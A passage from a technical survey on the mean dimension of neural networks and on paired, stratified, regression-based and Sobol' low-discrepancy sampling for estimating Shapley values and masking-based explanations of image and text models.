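| Uniformly random grey | 1.61 to 1.71 | 5.61 to 9.90, but 4,109 for digit 1 |
| That pixel's values in all images | 1.70 to 1.90 | 3.43 to 8.77 |
| That pixel's values in images of one digit | 1.35 to 1.92 | 2.83 to 36.12 |

The logits have a low mean dimension under every distribution, although the function has 784 inputs. Softmax raises it because exponentiation turns sums into products. Suppose a logit is the sum of many small, independent Gaussian effects with total variance λ. The logit is additive, so its mean dimension is 1, but its exponential has a mean dimension of

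λ / (1 − e^(−λ)).

This exponential has a mean dimension of 1.6 if the logit's standard deviation is 1, and 9 if it is 3. A probability close to zero behaves much like such an exponential, while one close to 1 levels off. That may explain why the probability of a digit had a mean dimension of only 2.9 to 4.2 on pixels from images of the same digit. The mean dimension of 36 is for the probability of a 0 on pixels from images of 1s.

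The two estimates for digit 1 under random noise are impossible, since the mean dimension of a function of 784 inputs cannot exceed 784. Hoyt and Owen attribute them to the tiny variance of the predicted probability of a 1. The network presumably almost never classifies noise as a 1, so both the numerator and σ² depend on a few rare spikes. If the runs for the numerator include a spike that the runs for σ² miss, the ratio can take almost any value. An estimate of mean dimension is only meaningful if the output varies enough for the sample to measure σ² well.

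### Deeper networks for colour images

In *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks*, Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo (2022) redrew principal components rather than separate pixels. Principal components are uncorrelated, and using them keeps the inputs closer to real images. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour images in ten classes, and then added a layer in front that converts principal components back into pixels. They redrew a component by copying its value from another image. The output they analysed was the negative logarithm of the probability of the true class.

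The mean dimension was 2.97 for LeNet-5, 5.55 for DenseNet-121 and 7.91 for ResNet-101. LeNet-5 is an early, shallow design, while the other two have 121 and 101 layers respectively. The two deeper networks misclassified about 20% of test images, compared with 30% for LeNet-5. A second series varied only the depth of ResNet.

| Layers in ResNet | 18 | 34 | 50 | 101 | 152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
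| Mean dimension | 6.14 | 6.29 | 7.65 | 8.06 | 7.80 |

Increasing depth beyond 50 layers made little difference to the mean dimension. In all the networks, the mean dimension rose during training and then levelled off, early for LeNet-5 and later for the deeper ones. Part of the mean dimension comes from the activation function alone. With 200 independent Gaussian inputs, a small network with random weights had a mean dimension of 1.86 with ReLU units and 1.05 with tanh units.

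These values are less reliable than those for the digit logits, because uncorrelated components can still depend on one another. When Hahn and colleagues measured LeNet-5 layer by layer, some layers had average values below 1, with a low of 0.79. Values below 1 are impossible for a function of independent inputs. Switching from principal components to the patches that an explanation hides can also raise or lower a network's mean dimension, just as a Brownian bridge changes the interactions in an option's payoff.

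Demyanenko, Feinauer and colleagues (2024), in *The twin peaks of learning neural networks*, avoided dependence between inputs by setting each one independently to −1 or +1. The numerator of ν is then the total influence, or average sensitivity, used in the theory of on/off functions. They varied the networks' width instead of their depth. The mean dimension peaked where a network had just enough parameters to fit all its training examples, then fell as the network grew wider. They saw this in a two-layer network trained on 20,000 digit images with 20% of the labels randomized, and in ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 15% randomized. A stronger penalty on large weights (regularization) flattened the peak.

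For a network with random, fixed first-layer weights, they also derived a formula. If the activation function h is odd, as tanh is, then ν − 1 is proportional to

E( h′(z)² ) − E( h(z)² ), with z a standard Gaussian number.

This is zero for a linear h, so interactions come entirely from the curvature of h. The proportionality factor is the mean squared output weight divided by the variance of the output, so large weights that nearly cancel produce strong interactions. Training can create such weights when a network barely fits its data. Two networks of the same type can therefore differ in mean dimension because of their training, and a value measured on one can't be assumed to hold for the other.

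### What a mean dimension rules out

A low average still leaves room for high-order interactions. Let q be the share of variance in interactions of order k or higher. All other terms have order at least 1, so

ν ≥ (1 − q) × 1 + q × k, which gives q ≤ (ν − 1)/(k − 1).

The limit is attained when the remaining variance is purely additive and all the interactions have order exactly k.

| Mean dimension | Most at order 2 or above | Order 3 or above | Order 10 or above | Order 100 or above |
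|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35 (lowest digit logit) | 35% | 18% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 1.92 (highest digit logit) | 92% | 46% | 10% | 0.9% |
| 2.97 (LeNet-5) | no limit | 99% | 22% | 2% |
| 7.91 (ResNet-101) | no limit | no limit | 77% | 7% |

Hoyt and Owen concluded that their logits could not have meaningfully large interactions among 100 or more pixels, which agrees with the last column. But for a mean dimension of 1.92, the bound guarantees only that main effects account for at least 8% of the variance, and main effects and pairs together for at least 54%. The effective dimension could be as high as 92 by the usual 99% threshold.

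A high mean dimension is equally ambiguous. ResNet-101 has 3,072 inputs, and a mean dimension of 7.91 would be possible if 99.8% of the variance came from interactions between pairs of inputs and the rest from a single interaction among all of them. That split would be surprising in a real network, but the mean dimension alone cannot rule it out. To predict the error of low-discrepancy points, we need the share of variance at each order of interaction.

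### Masked words and sentences

Experiments on language models come closer to measuring those shares. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) masked each word or sentence of an input with probability 1/2, replacing it with a placeholder. They fitted the model's output with main effects alone, then with main effects and pairs, and so on, and tested each fit on 10,000 new masks. ANOVA terms are uncorrelated, so the best fit up to order r explains exactly the share of variance at orders up to r. The fits came from limited samples, so the measured shares are probably a little low.

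DistilBERT, a small language model, classified film reviews as positive or negative, and its output was the logit for "positive". Llama-3.2-3B, a text-generating model, answered questions about a passage (the DROP dataset) or several articles (HotpotQA). Its output was the log-probability of its original answer, averaged over the answer's tokens.

| Task and unit hidden | Units in the input | Main effects | Up to pairs | Up to triples | Up to order 4 |
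|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, words | 8–15 | 84% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Film reviews, words | 16–31 | 75% | 93% | 98% | |
| Film reviews, words | 32–63 | 68% | 90% | | |
| Film reviews, words | 1,024–2,047 | 59% | | | |
| DROP, words | 32–63 | 29% | 53% | | |
| DROP, words | 512–1,023 | 48% | | | |
| HotpotQA, sentences | 8–15 | 38% | 63% | 77% | 84% |
| HotpotQA, sentences | 64–127 | 53% | | | |

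Most of the gaps are fits with too many terms to compute. For the shortest reviews, the shares imply a mean dimension of about 1.2. For the shortest HotpotQA inputs, it is at least about 2.4, even if we count everything above order four as order five. Both cases have the same number of inputs, so that can't explain the difference. It may reflect the task, since a HotpotQA answer requires facts from several sentences, or the models and outputs, which also differ. Even the most additive case is less additive than the harder mortgage integrand of Caflisch and colleagues, in which main effects accounted for 94.1% of the variance.

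Some of the interactions come from phrases such as "never fails to impress" in a review. "Never" and "fails" are each negative on their own but positive together, which no sum of separate effects can express.

### Few interactions, mostly among few inputs

For long inputs, SPEX looks for the large interactions without listing every possible one. Its masks are linear designs of the kind that balances groups of image patches. It assigns each word a random row of eight binary digits, which gives 256 masks, and does this three times. Within each set of 256 masks, interactions are mixed together if their words' rows have the same sum. If only a few interactions are large, most of these mixtures contain at most one large one. SPEX then reruns each set with chosen words flipped between hidden and visible. An interaction changes sign if it contains an odd number of flipped words, so the pattern of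 sign changes over 21 to 56 versions identifies its words. The flips come from a BCH code, which can correct some wrong signs.

This takes between 16,128 and 43,008 runs per input. For reviews of more than 1,024 words, an average of 82 terms, main effects included, explained 71% of the variance. Kang and colleagues report that most of the interactions they recovered had fewer than five members, but they set the code to handle interactions of up to about five members. The unexplained 29% could therefore include larger interactions as well as many small effects.

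*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reached the same accuracy with about a tenth of the runs by using a pattern among the largest interactions. When an interaction was among the largest, usually more than 80% of the groups formed by removing one of its members were too. This held for reviews of 256 to 512 words and for CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. The CLIP inputs had 60 to 85 units, 48 of them image patches, and the image encoder was a vision transformer. About 200 terms were enough for both tasks.

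On/off masks make such a hierarchy likely. Suppose an output rises only when three particular words are all visible. The output then depends on the product of three on/off variables, and expanding that product gives equal coefficients to the three words, their three pairs and the triple. Main effects account for 3/7 of the variance, pairs for another 3/7 and the triple for only 1/7, so the mean dimension is about 1.7 even though the rule involves three words. This favours low-discrepancy masks, which average main effects and pairs well.

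Two later papers also found that a few interactions dominate. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions closely reproduced a language model's output on every possible masked version of an input. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern across several models and datasets. However, a few dominant interactions can still be of high order, since an output that depended on a single interaction among fifty words would be as sparse as possible.

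Sparsity affects how the error of a linear design varies between designs, because each interaction either averages out exactly or enters the estimate at full size. With 1,024 masks, random rows and 100 interactions that matter, about nine in ten designs have no error from those interactions, and the rest have a large error.

Sensitivity measurements put an upper limit on how much terms of very high degree contribute to a network's output. Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, applied correlated noise to all inputs at once and measured how well the output kept its value. If the correlation is ρ and the output loses a fraction δ of its mean square, terms of degree k or above can hold at most δ/(1 − ρ^k) of that mean square. By this limit, terms of degree 15 and above held at most 2% in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and Gemma for 256-token inputs. A limit based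 on average sensitivity was looser, reaching 19% for RoBERTa.

These percentages are shares of the output's mean square, which includes its mean, rather than of its variance. If an output has mean 10 and standard deviation 1, its variance makes up only 1% of the mean square, so a 2% limit excludes nothing. Theory gives some reason to think that transformers avoid the worst case, the product of all the inputs' signs, for which low-discrepancy points are useless. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) argues that transformers are biased towards functions with low average sensitivity, and this product has the highest possible sensitivity. Haris and colleagues cite evidence that transformers have difficulty learning it.

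Haris and colleagues also used gradients to measure each token's influence. Only five to ten of the 256 tokens each had at least a tenth of the total, so together they had at least half. The first and last tokens were the most influential, so a program could assign them the best Sobol' coordinates without any extra runs.

### Attention heads

The same methods apply to a model's internal parts. Butler and colleagues switched off random subsets of the 96 attention heads (units that move information between tokens) in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B and measured its accuracy on 120 history questions. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for a larger share of the variance in deeper layers. Low-discrepancy sampling may therefore work better for early layers than for late ones.

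Some questions about heads hardly require modeling interactions. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), a method that fits only main effects searched all 1,024 heads of the same model for the five most important to mathematics. With 300 evaluations, it did about as well as ProxySPEX did when searching only 96 heads with 500 evaluations. However, ProxySPEX originally used 5,000 evaluations. Finding the top five heads is also easier than estimating each head's score, because interactions still add noise to an estimate even when they don't change the ranking.

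### Masking rate, output and grouping

The share of variance in interactions depends on how often an explanation method hides things. Take an output that rises only when two patches are both visible, and let each be visible with probability p. The interaction's share of the variance is

(1 − p) / (1 + p),

which is 82% at p = 0.1, 33% at p = 0.5 and 5% at p = 0.9. Masks that hide little make the same model look almost additive. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, favour a high p for a different reason, which is that heavily masked images become unrecognizable and captions ambiguous. They also show that the choice affects the explanation itself. In a model with only main effects and pairs, a patch's score is its own effect plus p times the sum of its pair effects. An auditor who raises p to make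 sampling easier is therefore estimating a different score. Shapley values average over all p from 0 to 1, so their estimators face both the easy and the hard cases.

Using logits instead of probabilities can also lower the interaction order, as the digit classifier shows. Random-mask scores in *RISE* average a probability, so they include any interactions softmax adds. But a logit can keep rising after the probability has levelled off near 1, so a patch can change the logit with almost no effect on the probability.

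If pixels still vary independently, grouping them into patches can only lower the mean dimension, because an interaction between pixels in the same patch becomes part of that patch's main effect. But in practice, an explanation method hides all the pixels of a patch together, which makes the changes larger. Suppose each of the 256 pixels in a patch adds an amount a to a logit when visible. Hiding each pixel independently half the time gives the patch's total a standard deviation of 8a, while hiding them all together half the time gives 128a. A network that is nearly linear over the smaller range may be strongly curved over the larger one, so low mean dimensions for single pixels do not imply low ones for patches.

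## Experiments on Shapley value estimates

Researchers have compared low-discrepancy and random sampling for Shapley values using equal numbers of model runs. The standard estimator averages the change in output each feature causes over n random orderings of the d features, and each ordering takes d + 1 runs. For an image divided into 256 tiles, 25,700 runs cover only 100 orderings, so a low-discrepancy method has very few points to spread over a space with hundreds of dimensions.

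### A discrepancy for orderings

The theorems for the unit cube do not extend to orderings, so Mitchell and colleagues defined a discrepancy for orderings directly. They started from a measure of similarity called the Mallows kernel. If two orderings disagree about which feature comes first in a share r of all pairs of features, their similarity is

K = e^(−4r).

This is 1 for two identical orderings and 0.018 for an ordering and its reverse. (The 4 is a setting that worked acceptably in a range of trials.) Let c be the average similarity of two random orderings. It has an exact formula, which gives about 0.15 for 10 features and 0.14 for 200. For n equally weighted orderings, the discrepancy D then simplifies to

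D² = (average of K over all n² pairs of sampled orderings, including each with itself) − c.

A set has low discrepancy if its orderings resemble one another as little as possible. The error bound has the same form as the Koksma-Hlawka inequality:

|estimate − exact value| ≤ D × V(f),

where V(f) measures how strongly f varies between similar orderings. Computing D takes only n² comparisons, whereas the star discrepancy is out of reach in high dimension. V(f) is also finite for every function of orderings, so jumps do not make the bound infinite. But finding V(f) for a particular network would require its output for every ordering, so this inequality doesn't provide an error bar either.

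For independent orderings, D² averages (1 − c)/n. With 1,000 orderings, D is therefore about 0.029 for both 10 and 200 features.

### Constructing the orderings

Mitchell and colleagues tried four ways to choose orderings. Kernel herding adds one ordering at a time, choosing the one with the smallest total similarity to those already chosen. Under mild conditions, its error falls as 1/n, where n is the number of orderings. Searching all d! orderings of d features is impractical, so at each step the program draws 25 at random and adds the best of them. A related method, sequential Bayesian quadrature, gives the orderings unequal weights, but its computing time grows as n³.

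The other two methods treat orderings as points on a sphere. Listing each feature's position, subtracting the average position and scaling the list to length 1 gives a point on a sphere in d − 1 dimensions. The reverse ordering is the point directly opposite. Conversely, sorting the coordinates of any direction gives an ordering. Orthogonal sampling draws random directions at right angles to one another and uses each direction and its opposite. This extends paired sampling from two related orderings to as many as 2(d − 1). The last method maps Sobol' points to the sphere through angles, as described earlier, and sorts the coordinates of each resulting point.

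### Results on tables and images

The first tests used boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees, on six tabular datasets with 8 to 107 features. TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for these models, so Mitchell and colleagues could measure the true error. They explained ten predictions per dataset and repeated every method 25 times. Among the older methods, which included independent orderings and stratified sampling, paired orderings had the lowest error on all six datasets, so they became the baseline for the new methods.

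Herding and Bayesian quadrature did well on the tables with 8 and 10 features but were worse than pairing on those with 90 and 107. Sobol' orderings were worse than pairing on four of the six tables. Orthogonal sampling matched pairing when there were few orderings and did better on all six tables as the number grew. It was worse than Sobol' orderings only on the two smallest tables, where the difference was very small.

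Results were similar for a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units, where orthogonal sampling again consistently beat pairing. On the table with 107 features, the methods' results differed less than they had for trees. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the network may have had fewer high-order interactions, in which case the choice of orderings would matter less.

The image experiment estimated Shapley values for the classifier ResNet50 on eight random pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each picture was divided into 256 tiles of 14×14 pixels, with hidden tiles blacked out, and the output was the log-odds of the predicted class. Each estimate used 100 orderings and was repeated 25 times with different random seeds. Sobol' orderings had the lowest estimated error on all eight pictures. Herding, Bayesian quadrature and orthogonal sampling generally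 beat independent orderings but were not clearly better than pairing.

If all six samplers were equally accurate, the same one would come first on all eight pictures about once in 280,000 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The error estimates are less certain. Mitchell and colleagues could not compute exact values, so they measured how far the 25 estimates spread around their own mean, which would not reveal an error common to all 25. This matters most for Sobol' points, which need randomization to give unbiased estimates, because the published pseudocode does not include that step. On the other hand, 100 is not a power of two, so the Sobol' points may have lost some of their balance in this test.

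Mitchell and colleagues do not explain why Sobol' orderings did best on images but not on most of the tabular datasets. Perhaps a tile's effect depends mainly on how many other tiles are already visible, since a mostly black image may be unrecognizable whichever tiles remain. Spreading each tile's position evenly over the orderings would then remove much of the noise. Stratified sampling, which fixes how often each feature enters at each position, could do the same, but the image test did not include it.

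The orthogonal method probably did worse on images because random directions in 255 dimensions are already nearly orthogonal, so making a few of them exactly orthogonal changes little. The test used 100 orderings, while a full set for 256 tiles has 510.

### Less advantage with more features

Mitchell and colleagues also computed the discrepancy of each set of orderings, which does not depend on any model. The table gives the averages for 1,000 orderings. The column for independent orderings comes from the formula above.

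| Features | Model runs | Independent | Paired | Herding | Orthogonal | Sobol' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11,000 | 0.029 | 0.027 | 0.013 | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| 50 | 51,000 | 0.029 | 0.027 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.022 |
| 200 | 201,000 | 0.029 | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

With 10 features, herding has half the discrepancy of paired orderings, so pairing would need about 4.3 times as many orderings to match it. With 200 features, pairing would need only 1.1 times as many orderings to match herding and 1.4 times as many to match orthogonal or Sobol' orderings, even though the budget has grown to 201,000 runs.

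Herding loses its advantage with many features because random orderings then all differ from each other by about the same amount. Two random orderings disagree on the order of half the feature pairs on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points for 10 features and 2.4 points for 200. With 200 features, the best of 25 candidate orderings is therefore hardly better than the first. Searching more candidates might help, but herding already took four minutes to choose 1,000 orderings of 200 features, while the Sobol' method took two seconds.

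These factors are only a rough guide to how many runs are saved in practice, because the bound covers every function of orderings. By this measure, pairing needs only about 15% fewer runs than independent orderings, yet it beat them on every table.

### Why pairing works

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues explained the success of pairing in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026). They split the model's output v into two parts:

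v_odd(S) = (v(S) − v(the complement of S)) / 2,
v_even(S) = (v(S) + v(the complement of S)) / 2.

Swapping the visible and hidden features reverses the sign of the odd part and leaves the even part unchanged. The Shapley values depend only on the odd part.

Comparing an ordering with its reverse shows why. If the features in S enter before feature i in the original ordering, then all the other features enter before i in the reverse. When i enters, the change in the even part is the negative of the change in the original ordering, so the two cancel completely. The change in the odd part is the same in both orderings, so the reverse gives no new information about it.

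Let V_odd and V_even be the variances that the two parts add to a feature's change in one random ordering. They are uncorrelated, so the variance of the estimate is

(V_odd + V_even)/n with n independent orderings,
2·V_odd/n with n/2 orderings and their reverses.

Pairing helps if the even part contributes more than half of the variance, and otherwise it hurts. Fumagalli and colleagues likewise warn that pairing is not guaranteed to help, although it did on every dataset in their comparison.

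The even part usually matters more because it contains the pair interactions. In the +1/−1 mask notation used earlier, flipping all the signs leaves a product of two or four features unchanged but reverses the sign of a product of one or three. Main effects are odd, but they cause the same change in every ordering and so add no variance. For a model with only main effects and pair interactions, one ordering and its reverse therefore give the exact Shapley values. The two orderings share the empty and full sets, so this takes 2d runs, or 512 for 256 tiles.

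Pairing orderings still leaves some noise when more than two features interact. Suppose an output is 1 when three particular features are all visible and 0 otherwise. Each of the three has a Shapley value of 1/3, because it changes the output only when it enters last of the three. With n orderings, the variance of its estimate is 2/(9n) if they are independent and 1/(9n) if they are paired, so pairing halves the number of runs needed for the same variance.

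Measurements by Kang and colleagues on masked text suggest how much this varies between tasks. Interactions between pairs of words accounted for about 69% of the variance that main effects left unexplained for film reviews of 32 to 63 words, but only about 34% for questions about passages of the same length. Pairing therefore probably helps less with the questions, although these shares come from masks that hide each word half the time and do not translate exactly to orderings.

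### Stratifying and the bias in Owen sampling

Another way to choose coalitions uses the integral over q of e_i(q), the average change from adding feature i when each of the other features is present with probability q. *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (Okhrati and Lipani, 2020) turned this integral into a sampling method, now known as Owen sampling after the game theorist Guillermo Owen. The method takes Q equally spaced values of q, including 0 and 1, draws two random coalitions at each value, and averages all the changes with equal weight.

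Pollmann and Staudacher (2026) proved in *On Importance Sampling and Multilinear Extensions for Approximating Shapley Values* that this estimate is biased. Their example has three features, and its output is 1 when at least two are visible and 0 otherwise. By symmetry, each Shapley value is 1/3. With Q = 3, the method uses q = 0, 1/2 and 1. Adding feature i changes the output only when exactly one of the other two features is visible. This never happens at q = 0 or q = 1, and it happens half the time at q = 1/2, so the expected changes are 0, 1/2 and 0. Their average is 1/6, half the correct value.

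The error comes from giving the two end values of q too much weight, so drawing more coalitions at each q does not reduce it. In this example, e_i(q) is 2q(1 − q), and the estimate falls short by a fraction 1/(Q − 1), or 1% with 101 values. The trapezoid rule, which gives the two end values half weight, reduces the shortfall to 1/(Q − 1)², or 0.01%. Mitchell and colleagues used that rule in their version of the method, so this bias probably explains little of why it did worse than pairing.

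Pollmann and Staudacher compared Owen sampling with unbiased alternatives, using the same number of model runs for each. One alternative draws each q at random. Another divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals and draws one q from each, which is what scrambled low-discrepancy points do in one dimension. A third draws the same number of coalitions of every size, without using q.

The experiments covered two standard problems from game theory, with 50 and 100 players, and three small machine-learning models with 8 to 13 features. Random q had the largest error in all five tests. Evenly spaced q and one random q per interval did about equally well, and clearly better than random q. Stratifying by coalition size had the smallest error every time because it fixes how many coalitions of each size are sampled. In the other methods, q only makes some sizes more likely than others, so those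 numbers vary by chance and add noise to the estimate.

Spreading a single coordinate evenly helps here, but ordinary stratification gives the same gain and more. Stratification has a practical limit, because every feature needs at least one sample at every coalition size. With 100 players, this happened reliably only with about 70,000 runs or more. Their method uses d + 1 runs per coalition, so one coalition of each size for 256 tiles would take 257², or about 66,000 runs.

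Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026), in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, combined a grid of q values with extra weight on very small and very large coalitions. Their method gives an unbiased estimate of a score related to the Shapley value, not of the Shapley value itself. They judged each feature ranking by removing its top features and retraining the model, which should hurt performance most if the ranking is good. By this test, the exact Shapley ranking was the best in only one of the four settings where they could compute it. A sampler that estimates Shapley values more accurately therefore doesn't necessarily produce a more useful ranking.

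### Regression on sampled coalitions

The largest improvements since 2024 have come from fitting a model to the sampled outputs. KernelSHAP does this with an additive model. In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) changed only how KernelSHAP draws coalitions. A leverage score measures how much influence one data point can have on a regression. They proved that a coalition's score in KernelSHAP's regression is 1 divided by the number of coalitions of the same size. Drawing in proportion to these scores makes all sizes equally likely. With ten features, coalitions that show or hide just one feature make up 22% of the draws, compared with 39% under KernelSHAP.

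Their method, Leverage SHAP, has an accuracy guarantee. Let γ be the squared misfit of the best additive model divided by the squared size of the part it explains. With probability 1 − δ, the squared error of the Shapley values is at most εγ times the sum of their squares, provided that the number of runs is at least a constant times

d·log(d/δ) + d/(εδ).

For large budgets, the second term dominates, and the guaranteed squared error falls in proportion to γd/m, where m is the number of runs, which is the same rate as MC. The regression helps because only the part of the output that the additive model cannot explain causes error, and that part may be small.

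Musco and Witter tested the method on eight datasets, using tree models so that they knew the exact Shapley values. The table gives the median squared error at ten runs per feature, relative to the sum of the squared Shapley values. The middle column shows results for a widely used implementation of KernelSHAP that adds pairing and avoids drawing the same coalition twice.

| Dataset | Features | KernelSHAP | With pairing and no repeats | Leverage SHAP |
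|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (synthetic) | 60 | 0.021 | 0.0046 | 0.0023 |
| NHANES (health survey) | 79 | 0.038 | 0.0041 | 0.0023 |
| Communities (crime rates) | 101 | 0.088 | 0.016 | 0.0092 |

Pairing and avoiding repeats cut the error by a factor of 4.5 to 9, and Leverage SHAP cut it by a further factor of about 2. Most of the first improvement comes from pairing. When Musco and Witter removed components of their method one at a time, pairing accounted for a factor of about four or more at every sample size, while avoiding repeats made little difference when there were many features. Part of the remaining gain may come from stratifying, since their program fixes how many coalitions of each size it draws.

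The odd-part theorem also explains how pairing affects a regression. Fumagalli and colleagues proved that paired coalitions split the fit into separate fits of the odd and even parts. An additive fit therefore gives the same Shapley values as one that also estimates every pair interaction. *PolySHAP* (2026), which extends KernelSHAP from additive models to polynomials, had already linked its approach to paired sampling. The later theorem shows that the pattern continues at higher orders, so a paired fit with three-feature interactions gives the same Shapley values as one that adds four-feature interactions.

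Fumagalli and colleagues used this result to build OddSHAP. It draws paired coalitions, fits boosted trees to the outputs to find the largest odd interactions, and then regresses the outputs on the main effects and those interactions. The regression has about one term for every ten runs. With fewer than ten runs per feature, OddSHAP returns the Shapley values of the fitted trees instead.

The table below shows how many times smaller each method's mean squared error was than that of sampled orderings, at roughly 100 runs per feature. A value below 1 means the method's error was larger than that of sampled orderings. RegressionMSR is the regression-adjusted method of Witter and colleagues, and the last column is a balanced experimental design that Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2025.

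| Model and number of features | Runs | Leverage SHAP | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP | Balanced design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 14 words | 1,440 | 8 | 20 | 13 | 0.4 |
| Vision transformer, 16 patches | 1,705 | 3.4 | 12 | 9 | 0.2 |
| Trees, cancer data, 30 | 2,281 | 3.4 | 0.4 | 26 | 170 |
| Trees, NHANES, 79 | 5,864 | 5.6 | 15 | 60 | not given |
| Trees, crime data, 101 | 11,126 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 21 | not given |

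With 10,000 runs, adding interactions to the regression clearly reduced the error. OddSHAP's error was at least 6 times smaller than Leverage SHAP's on every dataset shown, and 62 times smaller on the cancer data. But only two of the eight models compared are neural networks, and they have 14 and 16 features. Nobody can compute exact Shapley values for a network with 256 tiles, so the error reductions may not be as large there.

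The balanced design is the closest of these methods to low-discrepancy masks because it fixes coalitions in advance to separate the effects of small groups of features. It assumes that interactions among five or more features are zero. On the cancer trees, this assumption made it 170 times as accurate as sampled orderings. On both neural networks, it was less accurate than sampled orderings, and Fumagalli and colleagues confirmed that higher-order interactions were active there. Linear mask designs could lose accuracy for the same reason. The balanced design also needs a number of runs proportional to d², which is impractical for hundreds of tiles.

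### What is left for low discrepancy

Pairing, stratification and regression all remove noise from low-order terms, where low-discrepancy points also work best, so the gains overlap. For a pair interaction, two thirds of the noise in a Shapley ordering comes from single coordinates, which Sobol' points average almost exactly. But pairing each ordering with its reverse cancels all the noise from this interaction, so Sobol' points can't reduce it further.

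The earlier example with three features shows the same overlap. Without pairing, 60% of the variance comes from single coordinates. If low-discrepancy points averaged these effects exactly and did no better than MC on the rest, they would reduce the number of runs needed by a factor of 2.5. After pairing, only 15% of the remaining variance comes from single coordinates, and the reduction drops to a factor of 1.2. Balancing two coordinates at a time could save more runs, but it takes more orderings than the budget for an image usually allows.

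Two results in these experiments suggest that spreading orderings evenly helps in itself, because the baseline already used pairing. Orthogonal sampling beat paired orderings on all six tables once there were enough orderings, and Sobol' orderings beat them on all eight images. Stratifying might account for part of the image result. The much larger factors for OddSHAP and RegressionMSR did not come from low-discrepancy points, and none of the eleven estimators in that comparison used Sobol' or orthogonal orderings.

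A direct test would replace the random coalitions in Leverage SHAP with scrambled Sobol' ones and keep the pairing and the regression. The gain would probably be small, for the reasons above, but the change would add almost no computing time. In the image experiment, choosing 100 Sobol' orderings took 0.05 seconds, while running ResNet50 on them took about 40 seconds.

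## Experiments with masked images and text

*Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) describes the Sobol attribution method, the best-known explanation method that uses low-discrepancy points. The method scores each part of an input by how much of the variance in the output it causes. It combines Ilya Sobol's evenly spread points with his later sensitivity indices.

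The total Sobol index of an input is the share of the output's variance that comes from all ANOVA terms containing that input, so it includes the main effect and every interaction. For images, the inputs are the cells of an 11×11 grid, which gives d = 121. A mask assigns each cell a number between 0 and 1, and the program multiplies the cell's pixels by it. At 0 the cell turns black, at 1 it stays as it was, and values in between dim it. The method has four steps:

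1. Draw N masks from a Sobol' sequence as the rows of a matrix A, and another N as the rows of a matrix B.
2. For each cell i, copy A and replace column i with column i of B. Call the result C_i.
3. Run the model on the image under every mask in A, B and the 121 matrices C_i. This takes N(d + 2) runs, or 3,936 for N = 32.
4. Score cell i by half the mean squared difference between the outputs for A and for C_i, divided by the variance of the outputs for A.

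The half mean square in the last step is the quantity that Hoyt and Owen summed over pixels. The 121 scores therefore add up to an estimate of the masked model's mean dimension, with no further runs needed.

### Results on images and text

Fel and colleagues compared their method with RISE, the random-mask method of Petsiuk and colleagues, at its recommended 8,000 runs. One test was the deletion metric, which removes pixels in order of importance and averages the model's confidence along the way, so a low value means the confidence fell quickly. The table gives averages over 2,000 ImageNet pictures.

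| Model | Random order | RISE, 8,000 runs | Sobol, 3,936 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | 0.235 | 0.127 | 0.121 |
| VGG16 | 0.168 | 0.121 | 0.109 |
| EfficientNet | 0.124 | 0.119 | 0.104 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.137 | 0.114 | 0.107 |

A second test, the pointing game, counts how often the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box that people drew around the object. With ResNet50, the Sobol method succeeded on 89.6% of images from the Pascal VOC collection and 57.3% from MS COCO, compared with 86.4% and 54.7% for RISE. It took 6.4 seconds per image, while RISE took 13.2.

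For text, Fel and colleagues made the masks binary, keeping a word if its mask value was above 0.5. They explained predictions for 1,000 film reviews, then deleted up to 20 words from each in order of importance. For the language model BERT, the Sobol method's average score was 0.662 (lower is better), or 0.598 for a version that also gives each word a sign. The best gradient method scored 0.682. Occlusion, which removes one word at a time, did better than all of these at 0.531. It needs one run per word plus one for the full text, so a 100-word review takes 101 runs, compared with 3,264 for the Sobol method with N = 32.

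Fel and colleagues claim to match or beat the best methods with half the runs. In his thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) credits the halved computing time to quasi-Monte Carlo sequences. The experiments don't show this, because the Sobol method and RISE also differ in their grids, mask values and scores. The factor of two also comes from comparing default settings. The Sobol method's deletion score on ResNet50V2 had almost levelled off by 1,968 runs, at 0.123, but there is no matching curve for RISE, which might also have done as well with fewer runs. The supplementary experiments vary the number of runs, the type of index and the share of words kept, but none replaces the Sobol' points with independent ones while keeping everything else fixed.

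### What 32 points can balance

The 3,936 runs contain only 32 independent choices of background, because every mask in C_i is a mask from A with one cell changed. The low-discrepancy part of the method therefore has 32 points. If A and B are the two halves of one set, as is common in sensitivity analysis, these points have 242 coordinates.

Sobol' points cover each coordinate as evenly as possible, but they cover pairs of coordinates less evenly. With 32 points, the first rows of the Sobol' matrices can take only 16 different values, so in at least 399 of the 7,260 pairs of cells, both cells have the same first row and the pair cannot take all four combinations of bright and dark. A group of six cells has 64 such combinations, so 32 points cannot include them all.

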